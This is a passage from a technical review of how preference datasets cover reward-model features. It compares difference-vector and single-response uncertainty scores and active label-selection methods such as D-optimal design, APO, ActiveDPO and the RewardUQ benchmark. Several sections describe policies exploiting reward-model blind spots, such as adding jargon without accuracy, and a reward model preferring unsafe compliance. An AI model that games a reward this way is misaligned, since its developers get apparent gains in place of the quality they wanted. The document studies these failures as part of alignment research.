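| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | 16% | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Minimalist, budget-friendly traditional choices | 14% | 0 |
| Anthropic HH | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | 24% | +7 |
| Anthropic HH | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | 9% | −14 |
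| PRISM | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment | 23% | +44 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | 10% | +7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request | 27% | −34 |

Prevalence can show which contrasts are common within a dataset, but it is less useful for comparing datasets. Because four of 32 features are active per pair, the average prevalence is about 12.5% in every dataset, even one whose paired responses are nearly identical. A feature that never differs within pairs can't appear in the list, because the autoencoder learns only from differences.

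The sparse features predicted labels with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. They did worst on Anthropic HH, where their AUC was 0.587 and the reward model's was 0.789. The list of features is therefore missing much of what annotators responded to in that dataset.

Movva and colleagues also found that a linear model predicted labels better from the difference between the two response embeddings than from both embeddings side by side. Adding the prompt to the responses raised the average AUC only slightly, from 0.717 to 0.722, or to 0.726 with interaction terms. On Anthropic HH, however, interaction terms raised it from 0.647 to 0.674. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, where the prompt presumably matters more.

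### Variation among responses, variation within pairs and preference

A feature may vary across the responses in a dataset but be the same for both responses in every pair. It may also differ within pairs but have no effect on which response people choose. Methods that select features by their association with the label can fail to distinguish these two cases.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used existing sparse autoencoders to choose the inputs of a small reward model. They computed how often each feature was active in chosen and in rejected responses, then kept the 128 features with the largest gap in each direction. Suppose one feature is active in both responses of 50 pairs and in neither response of another 50. A second feature is active in only the chosen response of 50 pairs and only the rejected response of the other 50. Both features have a gap of zero because each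 is active in half the chosen and half the rejected responses. But no pair compares a response that has the first feature with one that lacks it, while 100 comparisons suggest that annotators are indifferent to the second. A matrix built from differences has 0 for the first feature and 100 for the second, whereas a matrix built from single responses has 100 for both.

Two other methods also start from single responses. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) sorts features by whether their activation correlates positively or negatively with human preferences. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* extracts concepts from response embeddings and selects those that predict the label. It finds that five to ten concepts account for much of the preference signal in six datasets. Such a list summarizes well what annotators rewarded, but a concept could be missing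 either because annotators were indifferent to it or because the responses they compared didn't differ in it.

High accuracy also does not show that a method has found the features people cared about. With Gemma-2-9B, the selected directions in *SparseRM* gave accuracies of 94.4%, 90.2% and 93.6% on two safety datasets and a truthfulness dataset. The same number of random directions gave 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%. Many different sets of directions can predict these labels, but reward models built on different sets may score a response differently if it differs from the training pairs in a new way.

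In LMArena, some responses use Markdown formatting and others don't, the two responses differ in this in 45% of pairs, and formatting raises the win rate by 19 points. In Community Alignment, responses differ on budget-friendly traditional choices in 14% of pairs, but this doesn't affect the win rate, so the data support a weight near zero. In ordinary chatbot data, models seldom express traditional values, although they can.

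### Responses that share a model's habits

If one model writes both responses in every pair, any feature that all its responses share cancels out in the difference vectors. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested whether sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of each word more random, or using several models is enough to avoid this.

In one survey, 15,000 people in five countries chose among responses written to express different values. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and the other ran from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values. People's choices spread widely over both scales. Yet when 21 language models answered the same 60 everyday prompts in English, their responses almost always expressed secular and self-expression values. Raising the temperature didn't reliably change this.

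Among sets of four responses sampled independently from one model, 15% contained at least one traditional response and 30% contained at least one that expressed survival values. Asking the model to write four responses with diverse values together raised these shares to 60% and 53%. If every set with a traditional response has exactly one, three of the six possible pairs in each such set contrast on that feature, so the share of contrasting pairs rises from 7.5% to 30%. Four times as many contrasts of the same size would halve the uncertainty score along that direction when λ is negligible.

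Whether candidate responses were sampled independently or written jointly affected what models could learn from them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had GPT-4o choose which response to a PRISM prompt better expressed a given value. They trained Llama models on these choices, then had GPT-4o compare the fine-tuned models' responses with those of the original models. When the candidates were independent samples, the fine-tuned models won at rates close to chance, even when the candidates were PRISM's original responses from 21 different models. When the candidates were written jointly, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o's errors are unlikely to explain the gap because it was the judge throughout, but the experiment doesn't show whether human labels would have given the same result.

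Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's pairs differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. In Community Alignment, whose candidates came largely from jointly prompting one model, they found a fairly constant style but more contrasts in content.

When both responses in every pair share a habit, the data contain no comparison between responses with and without it, just as no pair compared different citation counts. The policy can still change that habit during reinforcement learning, and only a matrix built from differences between responses would show this gap in the data.

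### Well-covered directions with misleading correlations

Data that cover a direction well determine its weight precisely, but the weight can still be wrong for the policy's purposes. This is partly because the options people choose between usually differ in many ways at once, which makes it unclear what drove the choice (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026, *From Weights to Words*).

A difference matrix can detect some of these cases. Suppose jargon and accuracy are separate coordinates that always change together, so all 100 pairs have the difference vector (1,1). With λ = 1, the uncertainty is 0.10 for adding both to a response and 0.71 for adding jargon alone, which is correctly higher because no pair tests jargon by itself.

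The warning disappears if the embedding doesn't represent accuracy. Suppose one response in each of 10,000 pairs has more jargon, and that response is also the more accurate one in 80% of the pairs. If judges always choose the more accurate response, the fitted weight on jargon is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, with an uncertainty of 0.01. A policy that adds jargon without accuracy then gains 1.39 points of reward and incurs almost no penalty.

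Something similar may happen with jargon in real preference data. In the Skywork pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, a response with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. They then had a language model rewrite responses so that the two versions differed mainly in jargon, and collected human judgments on 100 such pairs. Reward models trained on the Skywork data disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. For list formatting, the models disagreed with the majority only about 15% of the time, so a strong learned preference isn't always a mistake. Across five features, including length and flattery, the average correlation between a feature and the preferred response was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for humans.

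Poor coverage could also explain the disagreement, besides misleading correlations. Rewritten responses are unusual text, and their difference vectors may lie partly in directions that the preference data covers poorly. Computing the difference score for those pairs would help distinguish the two explanations. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the average rate of disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5% by fine-tuning on additional pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature loses.

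Other correlations are real in the dataset but don't hold elsewhere. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points. About 75% of the annotators identify as center or left-leaning, so they probably didn't penalize these responses out of hostility to the subject. The examples suggest that the subject was irrelevant to the prompt. For instance, a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or thrift shopping. Asking for responses with diverse values widened the dataset's coverage, but it probably also produced many of these digressions. A reward model could apply the same penalty to answers about cutting household emissions, and an uncertainty measure could flag that case only if its encoding included the prompt.

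Combining datasets can hide a conflict in the same way. LMArena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of unsafe content, while annotators for Anthropic HH and PKU-SafeRLHF prefer refusals of harmful requests. If refusal wins in 80% of 1,000 pairs and compliance wins in 80% of another 1,000, the fitted weight on refusal is zero. With λ = 1, its uncertainty is 0.02, lower than either dataset would give alone. The reward model would ignore whether a response refuses, and the low uncertainty would make the zero weight look well supported.

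Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena data, and it chose the safe response in 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. After they reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest contrast between refusing and producing unsafe content, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no loss on the other parts of the benchmark. With a fixed embedding, reversing these labels would not change the dataset's coverage scores.

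## Whether the choice of unit changes results in experiments

A developer can use a coverage score to decide which pairs to send to annotators, or to penalize uncertain rewards while training a policy or selecting a response. The choice of unit could matter for either use, but most of the experiments are about choosing pairs.

### Selecting pairs by the determinant

In each round of labeling, Shen and colleagues used a selection rule to pick a batch from about 20,000 candidate pairs, labeled the batch with a gold reward model, and then retrained their reward model. They recommend D-optimal design, a rule that searches for the batch that maximizes the determinant of Σ p(1 − p)ddᵀ, where p is the current model's predicted preference probability. A larger determinant leaves a smaller volume of plausible weights.

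Adding one pair with difference vector d to an information matrix A multiplies the matrix's determinant by 1 + p(1 − p)·dᵀA⁻¹d, where dᵀA⁻¹d is the squared uncertainty score. The pair that increases the determinant most is therefore the one with the highest squared score after weighting by p(1 − p).

| Difference vector | Predicted gap | Squared score | p(1 − p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
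| (0,1) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.197 | 0.049 |
| (0,6) | 6 | 9 | 0.0025 | 0.022 |

Choosing the pair with the least predictable outcome selects the first pair, although the data already cover that direction well. Choosing the pair with the largest predicted gap selects the third, as does maximizing the determinant without the factor p(1 − p). D-optimal design selects the second.

Finding the best batch exactly is a hard combinatorial problem, so Shen and colleagues approximate it. They compute how much the determinant for the whole candidate pool depends on each pair and select the pairs with the largest effect. This amounts to ranking pairs by the product in the table, with A built from all the candidates. The approximation doesn't account for duplication between selected pairs, which may be why D-optimal design did better with smaller batches. A second version also includes the pairs labeled in earlier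 rounds.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's harmless and helpful prompts, with responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B. They used batches of 125 to 1,000 labels and ran each experiment with five random seeds. The reward model was a small network on fixed embeddings. They measured how well it ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how highly the gold model scored its top choice. The two D-optimal rules did best on both measures and were more stable than the others. The paper shows the gains as learning curves and doesn't report how many labels were saved.

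The experiment doesn't test whether the choice of unit changes results, because none of the rules uses a matrix built from single responses. The most controlled comparison is between D-optimal design and the determinant without the p(1 − p) weights. Both use the same kind of difference vectors, so D-optimal design's lead is evidence that the weights help.

For choosing pairs, the mathematical case for using differences is clearer than the experimental evidence. A single-response rule can favor a pair whose label would be uninformative. Suppose both responses in a pair have the embedding (0,5). Adding them to a diagonal single-response matrix with entries 100 and 4 raises the determinant from 400 to 5,400, so the rule would rate the pair highly. But the pair's difference vector is zero, so a label would give the reward model no information.

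### Active selection against random selection

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) selects the pair whose difference vector has the highest uncertainty score. The theoretical version of its method, APO, includes the factors p(1 − p), but the practical version omits them, as does the Bayesian head in *RewardUQ*.

They also prove that random selection can fail. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts with two responses each. The difference vector, better response minus worse, is (1,0) for every prompt except the last, where it is (−0.5, 0.87). The better response has a reward 9.2 points higher on every prompt. If a developer labels 100 prompts at random, there is at least a 98% chance that the sample misses the last prompt and every label favors the better response. Maximum likelihood, with a cap on the length of θ, then puts all the weight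 on the first coordinate and picks the wrong response to the last prompt. With λ = 1, the practical version of APO would query the last prompt by the second round, because one comparison along (1,0) lowers the uncertainty score of the other pairs to 0.71 but that of the last pair only to 0.94.

The theorem measures the loss on the worst prompt, but the average loss over all 10,000 prompts in this example is less than 0.001 points. The construction also specifies only the difference vectors, so adding the same vector to both embeddings for a prompt could change any single-response score without changing the failure.

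APO's experimental gains over random selection were large. In the first test, GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier determined the labels. A reward model trained on 250 pairs that APO selected from a pool of 5,000 (5%) was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random pairs (40%). Das and colleagues then trained policies with PPO. The policy based on 10% of the pool, selected by APO, beat the one based on a random 40% in 60% of comparisons.

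The second test used Gemma 2B and Anthropic's dialogues. Das and colleagues built a pool of 8,000 pairs in which 56% had a gold reward gap between −1 and 1, compared with about 43% in the collection they drew from. They expected random selection to do worse in such a pool, so the design favors APO. With 2,000 labels each, APO's policy again won 60% of comparisons.

These experiments compared APO only with random selection, and the uncertainty score affected only which labels the reward model learned from. PPO then maximized the learned reward with the usual KL penalty and no penalty for uncertainty.

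*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) also derives uncertainty from the curvature of the loss around the fitted weights. *RewardUQ* groups this method with APO because both can apply the calculation to the linear head alone, and lists it among the methods that use uncertainty to select samples for alignment.

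### Differences between gradients

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses no separate reward model. As in direct preference optimization, the reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of producing a response and the starting policy's, plus a constant for the prompt. For each response, the method computes the gradient of this reward with respect to a small set of adapter weights and compresses it to 8,192 numbers by random projection. It selects the pair whose gradient difference has the highest uncertainty score. It updates the matrix used to compute that score after every selection, which discourages near-duplicates within a batch. APO's practical version updates its matrix only at the end of a batch.

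Lin and colleagues tested selection by gradient differences with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on Reddit summaries and on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions. In each round, the current policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the method selected 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs for labeling. Selection by gradient differences generally produced policies with higher average reward than random selection, APO, or a heuristic based on predicted reward gaps. In one setting, the methods had nearly converged by the last round.

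The comparison with APO leaves open whether gradients make better difference vectors than embeddings, because Lin and colleagues ran APO in its original form, which doesn't generate new responses as the policy improves. APO's weaker results may come from outdated responses. The same reward model both supplied the labels and scored the final policies, so the test doesn't show whether people would prefer the resulting responses.

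Lin and colleagues rescale the gradients to length 1 because a gradient's length depends on how long the response is. This also complicates the link to theory. If they rescale each response's gradient before subtracting, the gradients (3,0) and (1,0) both become (1,0) and their difference is zero, even though comparing the two responses would give information about the first coordinate. Rescaling improved results on WebGPT and had only a marginal effect on the summaries, so any such loss did not outweigh the benefits there.

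### Selection rules based on predictions

Some active-learning experiments provide little evidence about whether the choice of unit matters, because their selection rule contains no coverage matrix. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) starts from a linear uncertainty estimate, but its practical algorithm replaces this with the model's predicted preference probability. A prediction near 50% can mean that people were evenly split over many comparisons of similar responses, or that there is no relevant data.

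Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested another rule of this kind, which selects prompts for which the policy's responses vary most, then pairs with the largest predicted reward gap. They compared it with random selection on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, keeping the prompts, starting policy and training budget fixed. Across four policies of up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, the rule did not consistently improve win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

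Active selection sometimes prevented a collapse in accuracy on general benchmarks. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with a safety reward model as judge, average accuracy fell by 9.6 points with random selection but hardly changed with active selection. The standard deviation for random selection was 15.9 points, so a few bad runs probably account for most of the average drop. With a weak judge, some policies had win rates above 90% even though their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

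Oh and colleagues did not test selection by difference vectors. Shen and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both found that rules favoring large predicted gaps performed worse than a coverage score built from differences. The negative result from Oh and colleagues is therefore compatible with these findings, but it makes random selection a more serious alternative, especially when the current policy already produces varied candidate responses.

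The opposite preference, for small predicted gaps, has a better theoretical basis. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that standard designs look at the width of a confidence interval but not at whether it includes zero. If the gap between two responses is 5 ± 2, we already know which is better. If it is 0.1 ± 0.5, we don't, although the interval is narrower. Their greedy rule therefore selects the pair with the largest value of

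width − |estimated gap|,

where the width is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. They consider d pairs, each testing a separate coordinate, with one true gap of ε and all others equal to 1. Apart from constants and logarithms, selection by width alone needs d/ε² labels to identify every winner, and their rule needs d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these are 10,000 and 200.

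The advantage depends on the goal. Choosing the wrong response in the near-tied pair lowers the reward by only 0.1 points, so a developer who cares about average reward may not want to collect many labels for it. Label noise also matters. In simulations by Jayasinghe and colleagues, which rank items without embeddings, selecting the least predictable pairs worked best at low and moderate noise, but another rule gave better rankings at the highest noise levels. If an experiment changes both the unit and the selection rule, researchers could easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

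### The RewardUQ benchmark

*RewardUQ* directly compares four methods for estimating uncertainty, without using them to select labels. The first trains 20 small networks on a fixed embedding and measures how much they disagree. The second trains eight sets of adapter weights throughout the language model. The third uses direct preference optimization and measures how the implied reward varies when random parts of the final embedding are switched off. The fourth is the Bayesian linear head, which builds its matrix from difference vectors but scores single responses.

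Besides UltraFeedback and the Tulu 3 data, the benchmark includes a Skywork dataset of about 77,000 pairs. The models are generic Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The two methods that train more than a new head are used only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require. All methods are tested on RewardBench.

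The ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident mistakes. A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Let W be the share of correct predictions, C the share that are confident and correct, and F the share that are confident and wrong. With the benchmark's setting of 0.2, the score is

C / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − F / ((1 − W) + 0.2W).

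Suppose a reward model orders 80% of pairs correctly. Changing only the width of its intervals could give these results:

| Intervals | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Moderate | 48% | 4% | 0.46 |
| Very wide | 8% | 0% | 0.10 |

The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on UltraFeedback. Initialization had a larger and more consistent effect. Both methods did worse when they started from a generic Qwen3 model instead of a Skywork reward model, and they then fell behind the two methods that adjust more of the network. Skywork's earlier preference training had presumably arranged the embedding so that a new head could separate good responses from bad ones with little further learning. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ*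 attributes to overconfidence.

The Bayesian head's lead can't be attributed to difference vectors, because the method differs from the ensemble in the shape of its head, its regularization, how it estimates uncertainty and its interval multiplier (0.5, versus 2 for the ensemble). Every method also gives each response its own interval, so none accounts for uncertainty that cancels between two responses. A smaller multiplier can correct for intervals that are too wide on average, but not for excess width that varies from pair to pair.

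The benchmark could test whether the choice of scored vector changes the results, without training anything new. It would score the difference vector with the same head and matrix, and count a prediction as confident if the interval for the reward gap excluded zero. The multiplier would need retuning because the new intervals would usually be narrower. Building a second matrix from single responses would test whether the choice of vectors used to build the matrix changes the results.

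*RewardUQ* trains no policy, in order to evaluate the uncertainty estimates separately from the many other things that affect reinforcement learning. Its results therefore concern fixed pairs, none of which were generated by a policy trained to get a high reward from the model under test.

### From choosing labels to penalizing a policy

None of these studies changes only the unit in an uncertainty penalty, either during policy training or in best-of-n selection. AdvPO's test without reference responses comes closest, because removing the references changes the vector being scored. However, the matrix still comes from single responses, and the references also steer the policy toward answers known to be acceptable.

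Running the missing experiment with best-of-n selection would take little compute. The test data of Shen and colleagues contain 500 responses to each of about 2,000 prompts, and a gold model can score them all. One could keep the responses and the learned reward fixed, rank the responses under each version of the penalty, and compare the gold rewards of the top-ranked responses. One would have to tune the strength of the penalty separately for each version, because the scores have different scales.

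Without such a test, an uncertainty score's success in choosing which pairs to label is weak evidence that it will work as a penalty. To choose pairs, the score only has to rank those available. If the selection rule uses the score alone, multiplying every score by ten doesn't change which pairs are chosen, but multiplying a penalty by ten could stop the policy from improving. Choosing pairs also requires no baseline, because each pair already contains both responses.

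Errors in the score also affect selection and policy optimization differently. Suppose a score is accurate along 99 directions in embedding space but far too low along one. A selection rule will neglect that direction but still collect useful labels about the others. Training a policy to maximize reward minus the penalty encourages it to move along the neglected direction, because any false reward there is barely penalized. The result depends more on the score's worst errors as the policy gets better at optimizing.

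The factor p(1 − p) can even hide the responses that most need a penalty. In the determinant example, the pair with a predicted gap of 6 had by far the largest uncertainty, but D-optimal design ranked it below the pair with a gap of 1 because its label seemed almost certain. That ranking is sensible if the predicted gap is right. But if a policy has found a response that the reward model overrates by 7 points, people would prefer the other response by 1 point, and a label would be very informative. The rule gives the pair little weight because it relies on the mistaken prediction. A penalty based on the unweighted score of the difference would still subtract 3 points, before any multiplier, from the overrated response's predicted lead.

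Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's performance affects the policy trained on it. Das and colleagues found that better-chosen labels led to better policies in two settings, but those policies optimized the reward without information about where it was uncertain.
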